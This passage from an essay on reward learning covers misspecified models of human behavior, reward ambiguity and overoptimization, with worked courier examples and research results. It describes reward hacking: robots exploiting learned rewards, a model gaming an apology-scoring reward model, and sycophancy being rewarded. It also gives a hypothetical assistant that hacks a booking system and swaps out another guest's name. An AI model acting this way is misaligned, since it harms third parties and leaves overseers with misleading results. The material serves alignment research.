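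Brown and colleagues point to methods that let a robot detect when its features fail to explain a person's input, and then ask for input about what is missing. These methods help when the person has done something the features can't explain. But the courier never drove at night, so the machine can't learn from the record that noise matters.

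## The view that the model of human behavior is the real difficulty

The results so far about which rewards fit a courier's behavior depend on the observer having the right behavior model, and the standard models don't describe people exactly. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) cites a study by Orsini and colleagues (2021) that found detectable differences between human data and data generated with the standard models. A wrong model can exclude the true reward from the feasible set, so some researchers consider misspecification a more serious obstacle than ambiguity.

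### The easy goal inference problem

Christiano made the best-known argument for this view in an essay that Shah included in the *Value Learning* sequence. He assumes away nearly every practical obstacle by giving the learner unlimited computing power and the complete human policy, a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The learner only has to find "any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what that human wants". Christiano calls this the easy goal inference problem, and he thought it was wide open even for a person making fairly simple decisions in a toy universe.

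The difficulty is that the table includes the person's mistakes without marking them as mistakes. A machine that follows the table exactly repeats those mistakes. To do better, it needs to know which choices are errors. Engineers normally improve a model by making its predictions more accurate, but here the predictions are already perfect. If two accounts divide the same table differently into goals and errors, they still make the same predictions, so testing those predictions can't show which account is right. Mindermann and Armstrong later turned this point into an impossibility theorem. Asking the person doesn't help either, because the table already includes their answer to every question.

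Christiano expected ordinary progress in AI to produce machines that predict people well and perform as well as experts, so he focused on what would still be missing. He doubted that cognitive science would supply it. The most likely principled answer to what the human brain optimizes is something like reproductive success, which isn't what anyone wants to know, and researchers may find that the question isn't well defined. He accepted that the approach works in narrow domains, where people behave almost rationally and a simple account of their errors is roughly right. It can work for driving, but probably not for designing a city or running a company.

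### A courier who procrastinates

Suppose a courier can spend part of each evening planning the next day's route. The effort has a reward of −9, and the time saved the next day has a reward of 12, so on reflection the courier would rather plan. But the courier counts any reward that isn't immediate at half its value, so in the evening planning seems worth 6 − 9 = −3. If the courier's choices are otherwise subject to Boltzmann noise with β = 1/3, the courier plans on about 27% of evenings.

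An observer knows β and the cost of the effort, but not that the courier has this bias. From the 27 evenings, the observer calculates that planning is worth 3 less than not planning, and that the saved time must be worth 6. This is the exact reverse of the courier's considered preference, which favors planning by 3. More data only makes the observer surer. If the courier keeps planning 27 percent of the time, the observer's 95 percent range for the net value of planning narrows as follows:

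| Evenings observed | Range for the net value of planning |
|---|---|
| 10 | −7.2 to 1.2 |
| 100 | −4.3 to −1.7 |
| 10,000 | −3.1 to −2.9 |

After ten evenings, the observer still thinks the courier might want to plan, but after a hundred the observer has ruled this out. A machine that manages the courier's evenings using the reward the observer has inferred will never plan, so the courier ends up worse off than without the machine.

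A wider range of observations can reveal the error. Suppose the courier sometimes has to decide at noon whether to plan that evening. The effort and the benefit are then both in the future, so the courier halves both, and planning seems to be worth 6 − 4.5 = 1.5. The courier chooses to plan about 62 percent of the time. An observer who sees both the noon and the evening decisions will notice that no single reward fits them all.

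But the observer still can't tell which decisions are mistaken, which is Christiano's problem on a small scale. The courier may procrastinate in the evening. Or planning may really be worth −3 because the evenings are exhausting, and the courier may underestimate the effort by 4.5 at noon. Both accounts predict 62 percent at noon and 27 percent in the evening.

An observer who knows that the courier procrastinates doesn't need to know exactly how much. If the observer believes that the courier counts later rewards at 0.6 of their value instead of 0.5, the observer infers that the saved time is worth 10 and still concludes that planning is worthwhile. The observer reaches the wrong conclusion only if the assumed figure is above two thirds.

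### Mistakes about what people know and can do

An observer can also misread someone who isn't irrational. In their post on IRL with misspecified models, Steinhardt and Evans warn that the observer may be wrong about the information a person has. Suppose the courier believes that the muddy shortcut succeeds nine times in ten, but after a week of rain it succeeds only half the time. The observer knows the true odds and assumes that the courier does too. The courier treats the shortcut as worth 9 a trip. If a delivery by the shortcut is worth 10, the observer must conclude that the courier likes landing in the ditch and values it at 8, since 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 8 = 9. A machine with this reward keeps taking the shortcut without tire chains because it values that at 9 a trip. The shortcut is really worth 5, and renting chains would bring in 8.

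Steinhardt and Evans also consider mistakes about a person's options. An observer who wrongly thinks someone could have taken an action may infer that the person strongly prefers not to take it. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) examines this kind of error. According to Skalse and Abate, the paper shows that such errors can be catastrophic.

This can happen with the tire chains. Suppose the courier has the harsh reward, with the ditch at −90, but has never heard of the garage that rents out chains, and the observer assumes that the courier knows about it. On trips through the mud, the observer expects a courier with the harsh reward to use chains about 95 percent of the time, and one with the mild reward, who doesn't mind the ditch, about 42 percent of the time. Each trip without chains therefore favors the mild reward by about 12 to 1. Three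 such trips favor it by more than 1,800 to 1, so the observer becomes almost certain, wrongly, that the courier doesn't mind the ditch.

Steinhardt and Evans identify long-term plans as another source of error. Someone may do many things that bring benefits only after the observer has stopped watching. A courier who spends a month on slow back streets to learn the district would seem to like back streets.

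### What the standard models tolerate

Skalse and Abate (2023) studied how wrong a behavior model can be before the learned reward becomes useless. Their learner has unlimited data and fits its model to a demonstrator who actually behaves in some other way. They count the model as robust to this difference if the learned reward always has the same optimal policies as the true reward or, by a stricter standard, the same ranking of all policies.

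The optimality model is not robust to any difference, by either standard. Suppose, for example, that the courier takes the main road by mistake once in a thousand trips. An observer who assumes that every action is optimal has to conclude that the main road is exactly as good as the shortcut. A machine with the inferred reward might take the main road every time, although that policy is worth 8 and taking the shortcut is worth 12.

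The Boltzmann model does better. By the stricter standard, it tolerates only a wrong value of β, but it still identifies the optimal policies if the demonstrator takes every action at least occasionally and the best actions most often, whatever the exact frequencies. It therefore works for a courier who picks a road at random on one trip in ten, but not for the courier who procrastinates, whose most frequent choice is not to plan. In general, the model assumes that a person's most frequent choice in each situation is the best one, so it corrects for occasional slips but not for a bias strong enough to change what the person usually does.

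An observer must also assume a discount factor and the dynamics. Skalse and Abate (2023) showed that any error in either can lead to a reward with the wrong optimal policies. They presumed then that a small error would do little damage, but in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) they proved that even the smallest error can leave the learned reward about 0.5 or more away from the true one, on their scale from 0 to 1. Almost any two rewards picked at random are about 0.5 apart, so a learned reward at that distance gives almost no information about what the person wants. This result holds for all three standard models, and for nearly any other model in which people discount at a constant rate and care about expected rewards.

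These proofs use the same hidden changes to the reward as the theorems about deployment, so the damage again depends on how large the hidden rewards are. Suppose the rain lowers the shortcut's true success rate only to 0.88, while the courier still believes it is 0.9. The observer then estimates the ditch's reward at 1.7 instead of 0 with the mild reward, and at −72 instead of −90 with the harsh reward, an error about eleven times as large.

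How the machine uses the learned reward also matters. Suppose an observer assumes the wrong discount factor for a Boltzmann-rational courier, and the machine then plans with that same factor. The errors in the reward and the factor cancel, reproducing the courier's own comparisons between actions, so the machine still finds the policy that is best by the courier's reward and discounting. Problems arise when an engineer corrects the factor without learning the reward again. (The correct factor is hard to know. Skalse and Abate note that published estimates of how much people discount the future cover a fairly large range.) With dynamics, the same cancellation makes the machine repeat the courier's mistakes. If the courier overrates a muddy road, a machine that plans with the observer's assumed dynamics will choose the road that the courier wrongly thought best.

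Skalse and Abate's broadest theorem covers every *continuous* behavior model, meaning one in which a small change in the reward causes only a small change in behavior. The Boltzmann and maximum-causal-entropy models are both continuous. The theorem shows that no continuous model is robust to small perturbations. However little the person's behavior differs from what the model predicts, the learned reward may rank policies in the opposite order to the true reward.

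For example, if β is one third, a courier who values the first of two roads only 0.03 more than the second takes the first road 50.25 percent of the time, while a courier with the opposite preference takes it 49.75 percent of the time. A deviation of half a percentage point is therefore enough to reverse the inferred reward.

The example is not very alarming. As Skalse and Abate acknowledge in the long version of their work, the proof shows a problem only for rewards very close to zero, which people are unlikely to have and algorithms are unlikely to produce. But they add in *Quantifying the Sensitivity* that requiring rewards to have a minimum size doesn't solve the problem. A reward can meet that requirement by giving 1,000 for every rainy day, which no choice affects, and still give nearly the same amount for either road. To exclude these cases, the minimum would have to apply to the part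 of the reward that depends on what the person does. Most people whose wishes a machine needs to learn presumably care noticeably about some of their choices, so I think this theorem supports the view less than the results on biases and false beliefs do.

### Whether a better model gives a better reward

If small errors in the model could always ruin the learned reward, there would be little point in studying human psychology to improve the model. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reach a more hopeful conclusion. They describe the reward by a list of parameters θ and prove that, on average over data sets,

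‖θ_learned − θ_true‖² ≤ (2/c) · D.

D measures the error in the behavior model. It is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's actual choices and those the model predicts for the true reward, averaged over the states the person visits. A perfect model has a D of zero. Since the bound applies to the squared error in the inferred reward, cutting D to a quarter of its value halves the limit on the error.

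The proof requires that exactly one set of parameters fit the person's behavior best. It also requires *strong log-concavity*, which means that the logarithm of each action's probability, as a function of the parameters, curves downward everywhere by at least a positive constant c. Roughly, if raising a parameter has started to make an action less attractive, raising it further can't make the action more attractive again. For example, someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla because chocolate gets better. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem in which this natural-sounding condition fails.

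Hong and colleagues' theorem applies even to an observer who gets the procrastinating courier's preference backwards. D is about 0.46, because the observer's model predicts that someone with the courier's true reward would plan on 73 percent of evenings, and the courier plans on 27 percent. If the value of the saved time lies between 6 and 12, c is about 0.022 for the observer's model. The bound then allows an error of up to 6.5 in that value, and the actual error is 6. The theorem guarantees that a sufficiently better model would lead to a better estimate, but not that the current model is good enough.

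Hong and colleagues also bound D for particular biases, including a wrong discount factor. These bounds are proportional to the size of the bias, but they can be very loose. If a person has three actions, rewards of up to 10 and a discount factor of 0.45, and the observer assumes 0.5, the bound on D is about 11. By comparison, a D of 0.46 was enough to reverse the preference in the case of the procrastinating courier.

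Hong and colleagues also prove a negative theorem. When actions are continuous, for any data set there is a demonstrator whose behavior is arbitrarily close to the model, whose most likely actions are exactly those in the data, and whose reward the observer gets badly wrong. They construct this demonstrator by giving it an unusual preference for the actions that the observer happened to record. They consider such a coincidence unlikely in practice, and the construction violates log-concavity.

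Skalse and Abate object to the positive result because, they say, no single reward fits best in most real problems. They also call log-concavity opaque and say that Hong and colleagues leave it mostly unexamined. Finally, they reject the distance between parameters as a measure of error. By that measure, a very small reward is close to its negative, even though the two rank all policies in opposite orders. Multiplying a reward by a hundred moves it far from the original but doesn't change how it ranks policies.

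The two sets of theorems don't contradict each other, though. Skalse and Abate's results on dynamics and discounting depend on changes to the reward that leave behavior unchanged, and Hong and colleagues exclude such changes by assuming that a single reward fits best. That assumption is reasonable for an engineer who has to learn one or two numbers in an otherwise known reward, but not for someone who wants to learn an arbitrary reward function, and learning human values is surely closer to the latter.

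### Experiments with wrong models

Hong and colleagues' experiments also involved a single unknown number. In three grid worlds, a simulated person could stop at a nearby waypoint for a reward of 1 or continue past lava to a goal with a larger reward, which the learner had to estimate. Each move had a 30 percent chance of going in an unintended direction. Some of the simulated people underestimated this risk, and others were shortsighted. Larger biases led to larger errors in the estimated reward, but a small bias never caused a sharp rise in error.

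They then tested real people on Lunar Lander, a computer game in which the player lands a spacecraft on a pad. The learner had to infer the pad's position from how people flew. Ten people played, and the researchers trained a single policy to imitate them all. The players tended not to allow properly for gravity and often crashed before moving far enough sideways. The researchers then varied the learner's model of a player from a near-optimal pilot to the imitation policy. As the model got closer to the real players, the learner's estimate of the pad's position steadily improved.

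This is encouraging, but the researchers could measure how people fly toward a pad because they had put the pad there. They knew the goal, so they could tell which maneuvers were mistakes. Nobody trying to learn human values knows the goal in advance.

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan simulated biased people because an experimenter can't check an inferred reward against a real person's true one. They generated 20 random environments with ten states and two actions each. In every environment, three states each had one of four reward levels, which made 64 candidate reward functions. The simulated people had various biases, such as shortsightedness, optimism and an exaggerated belief in their control over events. A robot watched up to 30 steps of behavior and updated its beliefs by exact Bayesian inference, so errors couldn't come from a poor algorithm.

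When the robot wrongly assumed Boltzmann-rationality, it did far worse than with the correct model. In some cases it would have done better to ignore the behavior and keep its initial beliefs. If those beliefs make all 64 candidate rewards equally likely, a robot that learns nothing gives the true one a probability of 1 in 64. A robot that scores worse than this on Chan and colleagues' logarithmic measure has been misled by the behavior it saw. In a separate grid world, a simulated person who looks at most four steps ahead goes to a nearby reward because a distant one is beyond that range. The robot concludes that the distant reward can't be much better.

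Approximate models did much better. In many cases, a robot that assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength beat one that assumed Boltzmann-rationality. A robot that knew the person was shortsighted also did better, even if it was wrong about the form this took, for instance if it assumed steep discounting when the person ignored everything beyond a fixed number of steps. These results suggest that a learner needs to know roughly which biases people have, but may not need to know their exact strength or form.

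However, a more realistic model of human behavior isn't always safer. People who know that a machine is learning from them may try to teach it. For example, a courier might take an absurdly long detour around a muddy ditch to show how bad it is. The machine can assume either that people are teaching it or that they are behaving *literally*, as if no machine were watching. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, proved that the literal assumption is safer when the machine doesn't know which is true, provided that the person and the machine have the same goal.

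A teacher picks the behavior that works best with a literal machine, so a literal machine does at least as well with a teacher as with a literal person. A machine that expects a teacher does best of all when it has one, but with a literal person it can't beat the literal machine, which responds to such people as well as possible. Expecting a teacher can therefore lead to either the best result or the worst, while assuming a literal person avoids the worst. Milli and Dragan's data from real people supported the same conclusion.

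### Confident errors

Dragan, who co-wrote all of these experimental studies, later joined Google DeepMind to work on AI safety. In *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, a talk given after almost a year there, Dragan (2024) says she used to worry that a robot told to clean a room would knock down a house of cards because it couldn't predict that people would mind. A language model such as Google's Gemini now can. Her concern now is that developers have no reliable way to turn what the model has learned about people into the goal that they train a model to pursue, so they fit a reward to people's feedback instead. Asking the model directly isn't yet reliable either. In her example, when a model had to explain its answer, it rejected a way of making people falsely believe they were happy, but it accepted the same method when it only had to answer yes or no. Christiano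 expected much the same situation, in which machines predict people well but specifying the goal is still a problem.

Dragan gives everyday examples of bad feedback. In one, a user asks an assistant to book a table at a full restaurant. The assistant hacks the booking system and replaces another guest's name, and the user sees a reservation and approves. In another, someone with an addiction may reward answers that feed it, though on reflection they would rather quit. She also mentions a study by researchers at Berkeley, Anthropic and elsewhere in which training on human feedback improved a model's ratings from human evaluators while its actual performance got worse. Dragan also worries about two problems that come from gaps in the data rather than from the model of human behavior: harmful features that never come up in training, and features such as persuasion that are useful in small amounts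 and dangerous in large ones.

When an audience member asked about such gaps, she recommended that machines stay uncertain about the reward instead of settling on a single estimate. But she added that this doesn't help if the feedback is systematically biased, because the machine will then infer the wrong things.

The main reason for giving misspecification priority over ambiguity is that misspecification can stop the machine from asking questions. A machine that still has several candidate rewards can ask when they favor different actions. But after 10,000 evenings with the procrastinating courier, every reward the machine still considers plausible puts the value of planning close to −3. Not planning is best under all of them, so the machine calculates that asking would have no value.

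The machine also can't rely on a poor fit to reveal that its model of the person is wrong. Skalse and Abate point out that for any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability, there is a reward that would lead a Boltzmann-rational agent to follow exactly that policy. In a single environment, a learner that considers all possible rewards will therefore always find one that fits perfectly, whether or not the person is Boltzmann-rational. Observations in other settings, such as the courier's decisions at noon, can reveal that the model is wrong, but they don't show how to correct it. Even if the machine asked the courier whether to plan, the courier would probably say yes at noon and no in the evening.

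## Whether optimizing a learned reward creates the shift by itself

Suppose the roads, the odds in the mud, the discount factor and the van all stay as they were when the machine learned its reward, so every action still has the same consequences. A machine that optimizes the learned reward doesn't behave like the person who supplied the data, even in this unchanged setting. It spends its time in different places, where the learned reward may be wrong.

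Skalse and Abate's ranking theorem implies that this movement is harmless if the learner has the right behavior model and unlimited data from a noisy demonstrator. Real data is always finite, and a reward learned from it can be accurate on average but badly wrong about something rare. If the error makes the rare thing look good, optimization will push the policy toward it. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025), which Skalse co-wrote, addresses this problem and is subtitled "Low Training Error Does Not Guarantee Low Regret".

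### An average error of 1 percent

Suppose a dispatcher rates the courier's trips from 0 to 10. Of every hundred rated trips, 70 use the shortcut, which deserves a 9, and 29 use the main road, which deserves a 6. The remaining trip crosses an old quarry and deserves a 0 because it wrecks the parcel. A machine learns the values of the shortcut and the main road exactly but assigns the quarry a 10. Averaged over the rated trips, its error is 0.01 × 10 = 0.1, or 1 percent of the scale. The machine then drives through the quarry every time. Its regret is 9 per trip, the largest possible with these three routes.

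A simple bound shows what went wrong. Let ε be the average error over the data. For any policy, let W be the largest factor by which it takes some route more often than the data do. The average error over that policy's own trips is then at most Wε. The machine can go wrong by overrating the policy it picks or by underrating the best one, so

regret ≤ (W_picked + W_best) · ε.

W is 100 for always crossing the quarry and about 1.4 for always taking the shortcut, which gives a bound of 10.1.

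A low error guarantees a low regret if the data cover every option well. If each route made up a third of the rated trips and the average error were 0.1, the errors on the three routes would add up to only 0.3, too little to make another route look better than the shortcut. If the quarry made up one trip in a hundred, the average error would have to be below 0.09 to guarantee that the quarry doesn't look better than the shortcut. At one trip in a million, it would have to be below 0.000009. A language model can give an enormous number of different answers, and most of them are far rarer than one in a million.

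Developers usually try to keep W small by penalizing the machine for departing from a reference policy, often the one that produced the data. From the learned reward they subtract a weight λ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two policies. The best policy under this penalty takes each route with probability proportional to its share under the reference policy times exp(R/λ), where R is the learned reward. If the reference policy is the courier's own mix of routes, the results are as follows:

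| Penalty weight λ | Trips through the quarry | Average learned reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 1% | 8.14 | 8.04 |
| 1 | 4% | 8.98 | 8.61 |
| 0.5 | 10% | 9.09 | 8.14 |
| 0.2 | 68% | 9.68 | 2.88 |
| No penalty | 100% | 10 | 0 |

As the penalty weakens, the learned reward keeps rising, while the true reward rises a little and then collapses. Researchers call this *overoptimization*. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes work showing that the gap between learned and true reward grows predictably with the strength of optimization. It also describes a result showing that the true reward's rise and fall is inevitable for a broad class of methods that choose among a model's answers while the model is in use.

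The penalty limits how far the machine can exploit an error but doesn't correct it. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) add in *Helping or Herding?* that developers want the machine to depart from the reference policy when the departure is an improvement. Distance from the reference is also a poor measure of danger, a point Wahi (2026) argues more generally in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*. The policy of always taking the shortcut has a divergence of 0.36 and earns 9. The policy with λ at 0.5 has a similar divergence, 0.44, but earns 8.14, because part of its shift is toward the quarry.

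### Why rewards that fit the data disagree elsewhere

Discussions of reward ambiguity often merge three causes of disagreement that have different remedies.

Some rewards differ in ways that no data of the given kind could reveal. The standard example is potential shaping for demonstrations and, for comparisons, a constant C(x) added to the reward of every answer to a prompt x. This constant causes trouble only when someone combines several learned rewards. The median of five scores, for example, means little if each score includes a different constant. Eisenstein and colleagues removed the problem by adding a small penalty that pulls the rewards of the two answers in each comparison toward a sum of zero.

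Other rewards differ only in cases missing from the available data. If the courier never drives through the quarry, any value for the quarry fits the ratings. Further records of the same courier won't help narrow down that value, but a single rated trip through the quarry would.

Ordinary estimation error is a separate problem because more data of the same kind will correct it, although slowly if the relevant cases are rare. For example, the quarry might appear only once in the record, and the dispatcher might have entered the wrong choice by accident that time.

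Undetectable differences such as C(x) are partial identifiability in the full sense, and estimation error is not partial identifiability at all. Missing cases count as partial identifiability only relative to a particular source of data. The courier's own records can't identify the value of the quarry, but records from someone who drives there can. Amin and Singh call this experimental unidentifiability.

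By this standard, most overoptimization in language models is not partial identifiability. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) note in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a language model gives every possible answer some positive probability. With unlimited comparisons, every answer would eventually turn up, and if the judges followed the assumed model, only the constants C(x) would stay undetermined. In practice, an answer with a probability of one in a trillion will be missing from the data, just as if its probability were zero. The distinction still matters for the remedy, because people can label the rare answer, but no labeling of this kind would determine C(x).

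Ackermann and colleagues also identify an error that remains even with unlimited, unambiguous data. If the network that computes the learned reward (the *reward model*) is too simple to represent what people want, training finds the best compromise for the answers in the data, which is generally not the best one for the answers the machine gives after optimization. In their illustration, a reward model with only four hidden units is accurate near the initial policy but gets worse as the policy moves away, so the true reward first improves and then declines.

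### Accurate rewards and failing robots

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) showed the effect in simulations whose dynamics never changed. A robot arm had to reach a target, feed a patient with a spoon, or scratch an itch. For each task, the researchers trained a reward model on 52,326 simulated comparisons between trajectories, then trained a robot to maximize the learned reward.

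| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new comparisons | Success when trained on the learned reward | Success when trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In all three tasks, the failing robots earned more of the learned reward than the successful ones did, so weak optimization doesn't explain the failures. In the feeding data, the spoon nearly always approached the patient from the front, so a reward for being near the mouth and one for moving ever further in that direction fit almost equally well. The robot learned to move the spoon toward the head and even behind it. In the reaching task, fast movement was slightly correlated with success, so the arm folded up and spun.

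Tien and colleagues produced all 52,326 comparisons by pairing up 324 trajectories, so the data were less rich than the number of comparisons suggests. Few if any of the feeding trajectories showed what happens behind the patient's head. A larger reward model didn't solve the problem. In one test, it was closer to the true reward on the training data (a distance of 0.21 instead of 0.23, on a scale from 0 to 1) but further from it on the states the optimized robot visited (0.71 instead of 0.60).

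Eisenstein and colleagues found the same pattern in language models. For each of three tasks and three model sizes, they trained 25 reward models that differed only in their random seeds. On held-out comparisons of summaries, the 25 models of the largest size averaged 71.4 percent accuracy, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. Yet when two models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 summaries, they disagreed more than half the time. Reinforcement learning against one of the models reduced the agreement further. The training data determined how to score ordinary summaries but not the unusual ones that optimization finds.

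### How much better reward models help

If reward models make different mistakes, averaging them should remove some of the errors. Eisenstein and colleagues averaged five reward models from different pretraining runs to pick the best of several summaries. A larger reward model scored the chosen summary above the original model's summary 90 percent of the time, compared with 85.3 percent when a single reward model made the choice. Averaging five models that shared their pretraining and differed only in later training reached 87.3 percent.

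But the models also had errors in common. After reinforcement learning against an ensemble, about half of an assistant's answers were lists. Only about 8 percent of answers in the human comparisons were lists, and lists were no more common among preferred answers than among rejected ones. The summaries doubled in length. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a theoretical account in which independent errors cancel in a large ensemble, but if the members share a bias, the policy converges to the one that is best by the biased average.

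Shared errors also make an ensemble less useful as a warning. Collecting new labels where the members disagree would miss their shared error about lists, because they agree on it. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) recounts a study by Gleave and Irving (2022) in which choosing labels by disagreement worked no better than choosing them at random. A bigger model may not help either. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), three public reward models of very different sizes gave higher scores to sycophantic answers on a similar share of prompts.

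Another approach tries to base the reward only on features that cause people's preferences. In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) split a reward model's internal representation into two parts. They compute the reward from one part and train the other to contain no information about which answer people prefer. Accuracy improved modestly over the best rival method, by 1.2 to 2.6 points depending on the test, but the gain in robustness was larger. When they planted a stock opening phrase in most of the preferred answers and few of the rejected ones, a standard reward model lost 11.4 points of accuracy on similar test data, and theirs lost 1.7. If every preferred answer and no rejected answer had contained the phrase, it would have been impossible to tell from the labels alone whether people cared about it.

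In the same experiments, two reward models with similar accuracy led to very different results on math problems. One of the rival reward models judged 66.1 percent of comparisons correctly, and a standard one judged 67.9 percent. A language model trained with the standard one solved 67.8 percent of the problems, about the same as before training, but with the rival it solved 48 percent. With the rival, the learned reward and actual performance diverged during training, whereas with Yang and colleagues' method they rose together and the language model solved 74 percent.

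A judge that is more accurate on a fixed dataset can even train a worse model. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) used Qwen3 language models as judges to train other models to write stories. Judges that reasoned before deciding were more accurate on a fixed set of stories than judges that answered immediately. But the judges that answered immediately trained better writers in seven of eight matched comparisons, as rated by a larger model standing in for human readers.

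Training a reasoning judge raised its accuracy from 60 to 83 percent. A writer trained with the improved judge reached an Elo rating of 803, then fell to 501, while one trained for just as long with the unimproved judge ended at 542. The two kinds of judge also differed in how they had been trained, so reasoning itself may not explain the lower final rating, and a smaller follow-up with a different reference model was inconclusive. The result is still evidence against the idea that accuracy on a fixed set of examples shows whether a reward is safe to optimize.

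### Collecting data as the policy moves

But the dispatcher can keep rating trips instead of relying on the old data. The machine's first trips through the quarry will then get ratings of 0, the learned reward for the quarry will fall, and the machine will return to the shortcut. Optimization leads the machine to the most harmful overestimates in its learned reward, so rating what it does now is more useful than rating the courier's usual routes again. Underestimates are harder to find this way because the machine avoids any route it underrates. It then misses an opportunity but doesn't do worse than before.

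*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) presents a method built on this asymmetry. The method starts with a hand-written reward, trains a machine on it, and collects comparisons between the machine's trajectories and those of a reference policy. It then learns a correction to the reward from these comparisons. When a comparison contradicts the original reward, the correction could raise the preferred trajectory's reward or lower the rejected one's, and the method favors lowering. On control tasks designed to invite reward hacking, it needed far fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch. The simulated judges in these experiments followed the assumed preference model exactly.

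In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) put language models through four rounds of labeling, reward learning and optimization, with a large reward model in place of human judges. After one round, strong optimization drove the true score below zero. After four rounds, the true score stayed positive at the same distance from the original model, and the gap between learned and true reward had narrowed. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and a little overoptimization remained after the fourth. The trained models were small, with at most 410 million parameters.

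The results depended heavily on how the rounds were organized. The best results came from training the reward model on all the data so far and restarting the policy from the original model each time. When Wolf and colleagues instead continued from the latest policy, it often failed to recover from earlier overoptimization. This may help explain a failure that Tien and colleagues report. They added labels on the robot's latest behavior over 50 rounds while continuing to train the same reward model and policy. The reward model remained accurate on test comparisons, but the policy performed poorly. In a separate experiment, a penalty for leaving the training data didn't help either, apparently because the robot learned to exploit the network that measured the departure.

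When new labels are too expensive, developers can give more weight to old comparisons that resemble the policy's current outputs. Ackermann and colleagues weight each comparison by the ratio of its probability under the current policy to its probability under the original one. The possible error of the corrected reward grows in proportion to the largest such ratio, so the method is least reliable when the policy has changed most. In a summarization test with a one-billion-parameter model, it raised the win rate against reference summaries from 62.9 to 73.6 percent.

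Reweighting may account for only part of the gain. Ackermann and colleagues also moved the penalty's reference policy forward at each stage, and in a separate set of runs that change alone produced about two thirds of the gain. They also flattened the weights so heavily that a ratio of a million became about 1.01. Reweighting is also limited because old comparisons contain little information about behavior that rarely occurs in them.

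Collecting new behavior isn't enough if the same fixed judge scores it. In the experiments by Raychev and colleagues, the writers produced new stories at every step, but the judge stayed the same, so its errors were never corrected. In a case described in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026), a reward model had accidentally learned to score apologies highly, and the language model exploited this until its training collapsed. Scoring new apologies with the same reward model would only have repeated the mistake, whereas a person would probably have noticed it within a few answers.

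Repairing the reward with new data therefore works best when people can recognize the error and the developers can go back to an earlier policy. This is a good answer to much of the evidence from language models, because optimization mainly exposes gaps in coverage and estimation errors, and new labels can reduce both. But unless someone reviews the machine's plans beforehand, the machine has to drive through the quarry at least once before the dispatcher can rate the trip. Losing a parcel to get that information is acceptable, but some mistakes are too serious to make even once.

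## The value of catastrophes that demonstrators never visit

Competent people avoid mistakes that are too serious to make even once, so their behavior contains very little evidence about how bad those mistakes would be. Often they also remove the opportunity to make them. Once someone has fenced off a cliff, nobody has to decide against walking over the edge. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, add that people easily forget to tell a machine about such preferences because the world already satisfies them.

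### What a detour reveals

Suppose a road over an old dam would save the courier 2 per trip, but each crossing has a 1 percent chance of breaching the dam and flooding the town below. The courier always takes the detour. If the courier is optimal, 1 percent of the loss from a flood must be at least 2, so the loss is at least 200. The courier's behavior sets no upper limit on the loss, which could just as well be 2,000,000.

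A machine then finds a route along the foot of the dam that gains 5 per trip, with a 0.1 percent chance of causing the same flood. It should take the route only if the flood is a loss of less than 5,000. If the loss is 200, the expected loss is 0.2 per trip, so refusing forgoes an average gain of 4.8. If the loss is 2,000,000, the expected loss is 2,000 per trip, so accepting loses 1,995 on average.

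In general, a person who acts optimally and refuses a gain g at a risk p of disaster must consider the disaster a loss of at least g/p, and one who accepts must consider it a loss of at most g/p. Upper limits therefore come only from risks that people knowingly take. If the courier sometimes drives a heavy load past the dam to save 1, at a risk of one in a million, the loss can't exceed 1,000,000. But the range from 200 to 1,000,000 still includes 5,000, and a more careful courier would leave an even wider range. The lower limit also depends on what the courier believes about the risk. If the courier thinks the risk of crossing is 10 percent, the detour shows only that the loss is at least 20.

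### Waiting for a mistake

A Boltzmann-rational courier would eventually cross the dam by mistake, but in practice the wait is far too long. A person with a β of 1 (equivalently, a temperature of 1) enters a state that is worse by 20 about once in 500 million choices, or about once in 1,400 years if they face the choice every waking minute.

Each trip on which the courier avoids the dam is still weak evidence that a flood would be worse than a loss of 200, since a courier with a β of 1 who considered a flood a loss of exactly 200 would cross half the time. The table below gives the smallest loss that an observer could infer with 95 percent confidence from a record with no crossings.

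| Trips without a crossing | Smallest plausible loss |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 780 |
| 1 million | 1,470 |
| 1 billion | 2,160 |

A record a thousand times as long raises the limit by only about 690. To establish that the loss exceeds 5,000, the observer would need about 2 × 10²¹ trips, which would take roughly half a million years if everyone alive made one every minute. The observer therefore could not collect enough data to identify the value of the worst outcomes, and even unlimited data would not identify the value of steps that have probability zero.

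A crossing could also mislead an observer if couriers make the mistake equally often whatever the stakes, like the courier who sometimes picks a road at random. Suppose couriers misread a sign and drive onto the dam once in 100,000 trips. An observer who applies the Boltzmann formula calculates that a flood is a loss of about 1,350, whatever the true loss, and a machine with that estimate takes the route along the foot of the dam.

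### What an intact vase reveals

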